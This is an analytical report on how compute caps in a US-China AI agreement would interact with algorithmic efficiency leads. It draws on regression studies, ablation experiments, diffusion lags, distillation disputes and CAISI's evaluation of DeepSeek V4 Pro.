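The most serious weakness is the compute figures for closed models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish them, so Mertens and colleagues use estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas a commenter on Scher's post puts it at about 2 × 10^26. With the lower figure and the same coefficients, GPT-4.5 would look twenty times as efficient, a change larger than OpenAI's estimated lead over DeepSeek.

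Mertens and colleagues repeat their analysis without the 16 models and find the same broad pattern, with compute still the main source of progress at the frontier. This supports their conclusion about compute, but it does not make the comparison between American and Chinese developers more reliable, because the second analysis leaves out important American models instead of correcting their figures.

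The compute factors are also sensitive to the coefficient of 0.79, which has a standard error of 0.19. Varying it by one standard error in either direction, with Microsoft's developer effect unchanged, gives Microsoft a factor between 27× and about 230×. Whitfill's criticism also applies here, though less strongly, because separate developer effects allow for a company being better on average. A company may still give more or less compute to its best recipes, and either would bias the coefficient.

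The sample contains fewer independent models than its size suggests. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 entries on the leaderboard they used to 211 base models. Many entries are therefore adaptations of existing models, and the results of some small developers probably reflect how well they could adapt another company's model rather than train their own.

The data also end in March 2025, and they exclude reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. The study therefore omits much of the recent progress. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, but adds that companies publish too little about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. If developers now differ mainly in post-training, the study could understate their differences.

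Another problem is that developers can train for benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient without making their models more useful. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, since models apply what they learn to other tasks. It may matter more when comparing companies, if some train for a particular test and others do not. The ranking can also change with the skill tested. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Negotiators would need to know a state's lead in the capabilities they wanted to forbid.

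### Two states with the same chips

The data barely cover the situation an equal cap would create. In Mertens and colleagues' sample, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th percentile. Their estimate of how DeepSeek would perform with OpenAI's compute relies on the average relationship between compute and scores, and DeepSeek might do better or worse than estimated. A company with few chips has good reason to develop methods that save compute, but some of those methods might help little in a much larger run. A company with many chips may have neglected efficiency and could improve quickly once a cap made chips scarce.

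A country's lead may also differ from its companies' leads. A government preparing to break an agreement could order its companies to share their methods, so the relevant comparison is between the best methods available anywhere in each country. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this comparison because it estimates the highest scores, rather than the average scores, that developers can expect to attain with a given amount of pre-training compute. It uses six benchmarks and about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. A similar estimate for each country would be more useful for an agreement than company averages, though it would still miss any methods a state had kept secret.

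Two states with equal chips could therefore plausibly differ several-fold in efficiency, but the statistics cannot establish the size of the gap or which state would lead. To address this, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers choose the compute and methods themselves, so that a company's decisions cannot bias the result.

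## Training experiments on where efficiency gains come from

In an ablation experiment, researchers start from a modern training recipe, remove one innovation or replace it with its predecessor, and retrain the model. They then measure how much more compute the altered recipe needs to reach the same result. If it needs twice as much, the innovation provides a 2× efficiency gain.

### Removing one innovation at a time

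Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments on versions of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed level of error in predicting text.

| Innovation | Older method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
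| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation formula | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Inverse square-root decay | Under 1.05× |

Each change improved efficiency by less than 2×. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one token at a time. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts that the Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured a gain of only 7.9 times. They attribute the gap to modern components working better together. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each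 part contributes. Multiplying the published gains of a state's methods would therefore overstate its efficiency lead.

### Gains that grow with compute

The 7.9× is far below the 22,000× improvement between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 regression implies. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× at small scale. They therefore trained models of increasing size and fitted a curve to each design:

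error above the minimum = A × compute^(−α)

The minimum is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used. A larger exponent α means the error falls faster as compute rises. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage is a scale-dependent gain. It was 7.9× at one error level, 29× at a lower one, and about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. The two exponents imply that the advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the smaller innovations hardly changed the exponent.

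The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla found that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the older rule, though they admit that this is unclear for many models.

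The total gain over the LSTM is 3,360× when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for notable models in 2023. Moving to the Transformer accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7× and everything else for 2.6×. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

### How far the extrapolation goes

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed an earlier version of the paper, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. The 3,360× figure therefore applies to training runs that use more than 100,000 times as much compute as any LSTM run in the study.

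A small error in the slopes makes a large difference over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so the finding about where the gains came from is more robust than the total itself. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers.

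Progress at a fixed, modest level of capability may have been faster than these experiments suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to match the error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Growth in training runs cannot explain this drop, because the target stayed the same.

### Scale-dependent leads under a cap

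For breakout time, the relevant baseline is the best method the rival has. The 88% figure therefore does not measure the gap between two states today, since both already know the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If developers train ever larger models of this kind, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×.

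This makes it less reliable to convert a lead in months into an efficiency factor. Part of the measured yearly gain came from using known methods in larger runs, and a follower that knows the same methods would get that part as soon as it had the chips. A seven-month lead may therefore be worth less than the yearly rates imply. It could also be worth much more if the leader discovered something as important as the Transformer during those months.

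Suppose the leader has a secret method whose advantage grows with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. If the method gives a 3× lead in a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP, it would give about an 18× lead in a covert run of 10^26 FLOP. With the 100,000 chips of the earlier worked example, the covert run would take 29 days, and the follower would need 517 days to train an equally capable model. If the lead had stayed at 3×, the leader would have needed 173 days to train that model. At 10^22 FLOP, the secret method would be only half as efficient as the follower's, so the leader would have no reason to use it.

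A low training threshold would thus shrink the leader's advantage while both states complied, but a large covert run would restore it. Lowering the chip cap leaves the lead in a run of a given size unchanged, but it limits how large a run either state can finish before detection, and the secret method helps less in smaller runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than many people expect. If much of the threefold yearly fall in compute requirements depends on larger runs, the limit would slow that fall and weaken the case for restricting research. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

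Forethought is more pessimistic about plans that let training runs grow while holding back research, because methods that work better at scale become easier to spot as runs get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer until now, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100×, and researchers would almost certainly notice.

### Larger experiments in 2026

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data as well as model design, in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, and they trained models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because text-prediction error is not comparable across collections. Over the period, better data improved efficiency by 12.0× and better recipes by 3.7×.

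These gains did not multiply fully either. Combining the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data improved efficiency about 15× in total, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give 44×. The combined gain works out to 1.57× per year, well below the threefold yearly gain in the 2024 regression. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the benefits of newer recipes, some of which mainly keep large training runs from failing.

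Gains from better data may shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so Patel and Han expect them to benefit most from careful filtering, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. If so, a state whose lead came from filtering would have less of an advantage in a large covert training run than in its permitted models. Patel and Han did not test newly collected or synthetic data, which might behave differently.

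Another experiment, which used much larger runs than Gundlach and colleagues did, found an advantage that widened with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a method in which the model gains parameters during training. The researchers fitted a trend to small runs, and it correctly predicted the result of a run eight times larger, at 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP. The final model had 7.4 billion parameters and used about a nineteenth of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to match its estimated score. Much of that saving probably came from improvements since 2020 other than the growth method, such as better data.

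For post-training, nobody has published a comparable curve of efficiency against compute. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale. A model learns from its successes, so it must already solve some of the problems, and small models often solve too few. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips. The model's scores kept rising throughout, with no sign of a plateau. This shows the value of more compute, but not how much of an advantage one state could gain from better post-training methods.

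### How much compute new methods take to find

A cap could also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the hardware used.

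About half the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The examples in the table show how widely the compute required varies. The last column uses the chip speed from the earlier worked example and assumes the work fits on eight chips.

| Innovation | Operations in the original experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
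| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary position encoding (2021) | 9.6 × 10^19 | 8 hours |
| SwiGLU (2020) | 5.6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling rule (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design (2024) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |

The Transformer, which accounts for 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, was among the innovations that took the least compute to develop. A cap that blocked half the innovations could therefore have blocked much less than half the progress. On 16 H100s, the most the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, a team could repeat the Transformer experiments in two hours and the Chinchilla experiments in about six months.

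Nine of the 36 innovations took very few operations to develop, and most of the nine were ways to spread a training run over many chips. The tests could be short, but some required hardware equivalent to hundreds of H100s. A tight chip cap would have prevented the tests that needed that much hardware, but a training compute threshold would not have.

Among algorithmic innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although caps at those levels might slow it by 2028.

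The catalogue understates the compute needed to develop new methods because it counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. It omits failed attempts, earlier work and most later tests at larger scale. It also excludes post-training and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, it may overstate how much a chip cap would limit research, because researchers with few chips could run them for longer, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for methods that suit small runs. A long-lasting cap might therefore change which methods people discover as well as how many.

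### Confirming that a method works at full scale

Barnett's low compute estimates are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains depend on scale. Finding a good idea may take little compute, but developers may need much larger runs to learn whether it still helps in a frontier model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

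Small tests can also miss a useful method. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a Transformer addition, called a Canon layer, that showed no clear benefit in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. In models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, it improved results in every matched comparison. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra training or better data made the difference, and the smaller models may also have benefited, but by too little to detect. Each larger run took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or seven months on eight H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Under the draft agreement, such a run would require approval and monitoring.

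To confirm proposed changes to Beam, the company Reflection tests each one on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token). Its researchers accept a change only if it reliably improves efficiency across the series, and they treat differences of up to 5% as noise. They found little signal below 500 million active parameters, and every model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments was much smaller than that. Because the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, a test at 6 billion takes 144 times as much compute as one at 500 million.

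Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about small models. They found regular trends in models with as few as 4 million parameters when they tried hundreds of combinations of training settings at each size, but saw no trend with only four combinations. They then compared normalising before each layer with normalising after it, and reached the answer that the field had taken nearly three years to settle on, using as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

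Lourie and colleagues' method has limits that matter for a breakout. Its predictions held across about a tenfold range of model sizes, but extrapolating further magnified small errors. In the normalisation test, the losing design appeared to overtake the winner at large scale under one plausible assumption but not under another. They also restrict their claims to changes in model design, because changing the data breaks the link between prediction error and capability.

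A state that had tested its methods only in small runs would therefore take a risk if it relied on them in a breakout. In the example with the secret method, the leader finishes 89 days after its decision, a month before detection is expected on day 120. If the first run fails and the leader must repeat it in full, it finishes on day 118. After a second failure, it finishes on day 147, which gives its rival almost four weeks to respond after detection. A leader that had already confirmed the method in large runs before the agreement would be much less likely to lose that time.

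## How quickly AI methods cross borders

The diffusion lag between the United States and China averages seven months, measured from when one country first reaches a capability to when the other matches it. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. Up to December 2025, the best Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a seven-month lead in methods would give a 3.8× advantage in efficiency. But the diffusion lag reflects more than methods, so it cannot be used directly in this calculation.

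### Reading a lag off the capability index

For each day, Epoch AI takes the highest ECI score among Chinese models and calculates how long ago the top US score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, shows how the calculation works. In Epoch AI's later data, K3 scores 157.3. The leading US model was GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) from 5 March. K3 therefore matched the February model but fell just outside the one-point margin for the March one. Its lag was 5.3 months counted from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, or 4.4 months counted from 5 March, when US developers moved past K3's level.

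The lag drops when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a day every day. The lag, counted from the last US model that a Chinese model had matched, was 7.9 months on the day before K3's release and 5.3 months on its release day. By 1 September, when Epoch AI downloaded its data, no other Chinese model had passed K3, and the lag had risen to 6.8 months.

The lag estimate is also sensitive to small differences in score. If K3 had scored 0.2 points higher, it would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would have been a month shorter. The 90% interval for K3's score is five points wide, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

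Estimates of the gap published soon after Kimi K3's release ranged from weeks to six months. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks". Nathan Lambert suggested three to five months in Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, with a best guess of six.

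Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with the nearest US models and found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is unusually strong. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, but a small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay. K3's ECI score was also 3% below that of the best US model in July, which amounts to more than four months of progress.

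All these figures measure how long ago US developers passed the level that Chinese developers have now reached. scaling01 also estimates when Chinese developers will reach the current US level. It projects that, if present trends continue, they will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. If a leader stopped under an agreement, this projected gap would be the better guide to how soon a follower could catch up, though it assumes that each country's supply of chips keeps growing as it has.

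Open-weight models also trail closed ones, which developers offer only as a service. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. The newer study counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this gap resembles the national one, but Epoch AI used different tests for the two. The drop from seven months to four is therefore no evidence that China is catching up. The gap in cyber skills does seem to have narrowed. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

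### Papers, published weights and theft

Published papers spread methods between China and the United States in both directions. Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, introduced rotary position encoding in 2021, and Meta later built it into its Llama models. In April 2024, Meta researchers published a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, and DeepSeek used a version of it in V3 that December. A paper usually explains an idea and gives some evidence for it, but other developers still have to make it work at scale.

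A model's published weights reveal its design and give anyone a finished model to build on. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used the design of Meta's Llama for Yi-34B, which it trained from scratch and released in November 2023. Yi-34B scored 117.0 on the ECI, compared with 113.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released three and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Yi-34B took about three-quarters as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. 01.AI had to supply its own training data and most of the training recipe, because published weights do not include them.

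Researchers who move to another country take what they know with them, and companies' unpublished work can also be stolen. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. It is unclear whether the files helped anyone train a better model. Stealing the weights of a forbidden system would be far more serious, because the thief would have the system without training it, and the breakout formula would no longer apply.

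### DeepSeek-R1 and rediscovery

Developers can also rediscover a method once they know that it works. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which followed OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. The company explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through problems before answering, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

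DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1. R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above o1-preview (135.8) but below the full o1 (142.7), which OpenAI had released 34 days before R1. DeepSeek did not come within a point of the full o1 until it updated R1 in May, 5.3 months after the full o1's release.

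DeepSeek described its method in a paper. It took its existing model, V3, and had the model attempt each problem several times. A program scored the attempts, and training made the model more likely to produce those that beat the average for that problem. An experimental version learned this way without any worked examples of reasoning, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to 71%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further rounds of training.

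Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, most of it to train V3. A state with 100,000 chips, the number in the earlier worked example, could do that much computation in 28 hours. Under an equal cap of that size, the delay in copying a similar method would therefore be almost entirely research and preparation time.

The 4.3 months also start from OpenAI's announcement rather than its discovery. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which apparently led to o1. If so, the work was at least 14 months old when R1 appeared. DeepSeek might have taken much longer if OpenAI had kept the result secret, because it would not have known the approach was worth a serious attempt.

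How much DeepSeek discovered for itself in making R1 is also disputed. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, using about $30 of computing. Their experiment supports DeepSeek's account of how the method works, but it cannot rule out that DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of American models.

### The dispute over distillation

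In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They describe proxy services that hide who is sending requests, premium subscriptions shared between developers, and software that switches to another route when a US company blocks one. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and allege that DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1.

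Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, gaps in chip controls and distillation. It also argues that tighter controls and an end to distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers and campaigns for stricter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. DeepSeek's researchers answered a more specific charge during peer review of their R1 paper for *Nature*, saying that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training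 data came from the web and so would have included some AI-written text.

Independent observers mostly accept that distillation happens but doubt that it explains everything. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 ranked above GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on one of Arena's coding leaderboards, which would be hard to do by imitation alone. scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. Distillation could be the reason, but so could training aimed at public benchmarks, the fact that following is easier than leading, or luck.

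An experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper suggests how much distillation can help. Reinforcement learning alone brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47% on AIME, while training the same model on R1's answers brought it to 73%. The distilled models needed only about 800,000 examples, so billions of tokens from US models would be plenty for this kind of post-training. They would add little to pre-training, for which V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens. The alleged campaigns could therefore have saved Chinese developers a lot of work on reasoning, but the public evidence does not show how many months they saved.

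### Why the lag differs from the efficiency lead

The observed lag combines several influences, and most of them make the American lead in methods look smaller than it is.

| Influence on the lag | Effect on an estimate of the US lead in methods |
|---|---|
| US developers have more chips | Too high |
| US developers use models internally before release | Too low |
| Chinese developers train more for public benchmarks | Too low |
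| Chinese models use more computation per answer | Too low |
| Chinese developers distil US models | Too low for a system with no public equivalent |

Chips are the main exception. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese firms make up part of the difference by renting US chips abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its lag would then grow even though its researchers knew as much as before, whereas an equal chip cap would shrink it.

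Some comparisons suggest that a country can be behind in time but ahead in efficiency. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched the ECI score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, three months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8, so DeepSeek would have been more than four times as efficient as Anthropic. But this is only one pair of models, and distillation, benchmark training or a wrong compute estimate could account for much of the difference. Mertens and colleagues' older data show US developers ahead, with OpenAI more than four times as efficient as DeepSeek.

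Anthropic argues that the effects of chips and methods are hard to separate, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. If that is right, an equal cap would gradually weaken the leader's research advantage, but would not take away the methods the leader had already found.

Unreleased models bias the lag in the other direction. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The public could not use a comparable model until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, about three and a half months later. US developers also seem to spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the true gap.

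Benchmark scores may also make Chinese developers look closer to their rivals than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot tested K3 at maximum effort, where it usually used many more tokens than Fable does in similar tests. A model may match a rival's score this way but need more computation for each answer.

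These corrections can change whether an agreement looks safe. At a tenfold yearly gain, K3's lag of 5.3 months would equal a 2.8× lead in methods, and the follower in the worked example would have 45 days between detection and the end of training. If half the lag came from chips, the lead in methods would be 1.7×, and the follower would have 114 days. If none of it came from chips and US developers were another three and a half months ahead internally, the lead would be about 5×, and the follower would have no time.

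### Diffusion under an agreement

An agreement would probably slow the spread of methods. Once chips are equal, better methods become one of the few advantages a state can still gain, so governments would have more reason to classify research and stop companies from publishing it. Research restrictions would also reduce the number of new papers. Developers would release fewer models stronger than existing ones for others to distil, though a follower could still learn from those already available. Some of this may happen without an agreement, as Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary.

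Gan's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy would delay a follower. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and catches up about 12 months after the leader stops. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed but secrecy halves the rate of diffusion, catching up takes 17 months. With no diffusion, it takes 32. The leader would have more time to notice a follower cheating. The follower would be worse off, because the leader would keep its efficiency lead and shorter breakout time for longer.

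Secrecy would also make espionage more valuable. A government that could no longer read a rival's papers or query its models might put more effort into stealing code and weights. But it would have to know what to look for, and a rival that never announced a discovery like o1 would give it few clues.

Other parts of an agreement could spread methods faster. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, which would give the follower most of what it lacked. Inspections might also spread methods by accident. To check a data centre for hidden forbidden runs, inspectors may need to see training code, experiment records or details of how the chips work together, and they could report what they learned to their own government. They would need the most detailed records from the leader, which would also have the most valuable methods to protect.

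## Government tests of national models as a measure of parity

Inspectors could test each state's best model on the same tasks instead of counting chips. A model's score depends on training methods, data and researchers as well as hardware, so it reflects advantages that a chip count misses. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already run tests of this kind. They have measured how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones, but neither designed its tests to check compliance with an agreement.

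### From a score to an efficiency lead

If each state also declared how much compute it had used, inspectors could estimate the efficiency lead:

efficiency lead = (follower's compute / leader's compute) × 10^(score gap / s)

Here s is the number of points a model's score rises when its developer uses ten times the compute with the same methods. Suppose the leader's model scores 460 points higher than the follower's and took ten times the compute. If s is 300, the extra compute accounts for 300 points, and the other 160 mean the leader is 3.4 times as efficient. If s is 600, the extra compute should have added 600 points, so the follower is 1.7 times as efficient as the leader. Inspectors who did not know s could not tell which state was more efficient.

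CAISI measured the 460-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The compute ratio and both values of s are invented, because OpenAI does not publish its training compute and CAISI gives no estimate of s.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains, and two of the nine were not public. One was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

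CAISI combined the results by fitting the kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI, but it fitted the curve to individual tasks and gave each domain equal weight. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
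| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (restricted set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
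| Combined score | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggest a shorter lag. CAISI interprets them as showing V4 Pro about level with models released two months before it. But DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

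V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Prices are a poor measure of compute because they also depend on profit margins, but the result shows that a country behind in capability can still be competitive on running costs.

### Disputes over the method

Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks account for the huge gap in the combined score. The table supports this objection. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 35 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by only 4 points on the other six. Giving each domain equal weight increases the effect, because hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each. The three benchmarks would carry half the total weight across these nine.

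Brand and Lambert also point to weaknesses in each of the three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

Brand and Lambert also criticise how CAISI runs the models. It gives every model the same simple software and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert would give each model its preferred tools and prompts, but they disagree about what this would show. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

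CAISI answers some of these points in its reports without naming the critics. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them based on how poorly DeepSeek scored. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly. Using the same software and budgets for every model makes a comparison fairer in one sense, but it could still hold some models back more than others.

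CAISI's scoring of ARC-AGI-2 probably matters less than critics suggest, because it lowered American models' scores too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* notes that CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 63%, compared with an official score of about 69%.

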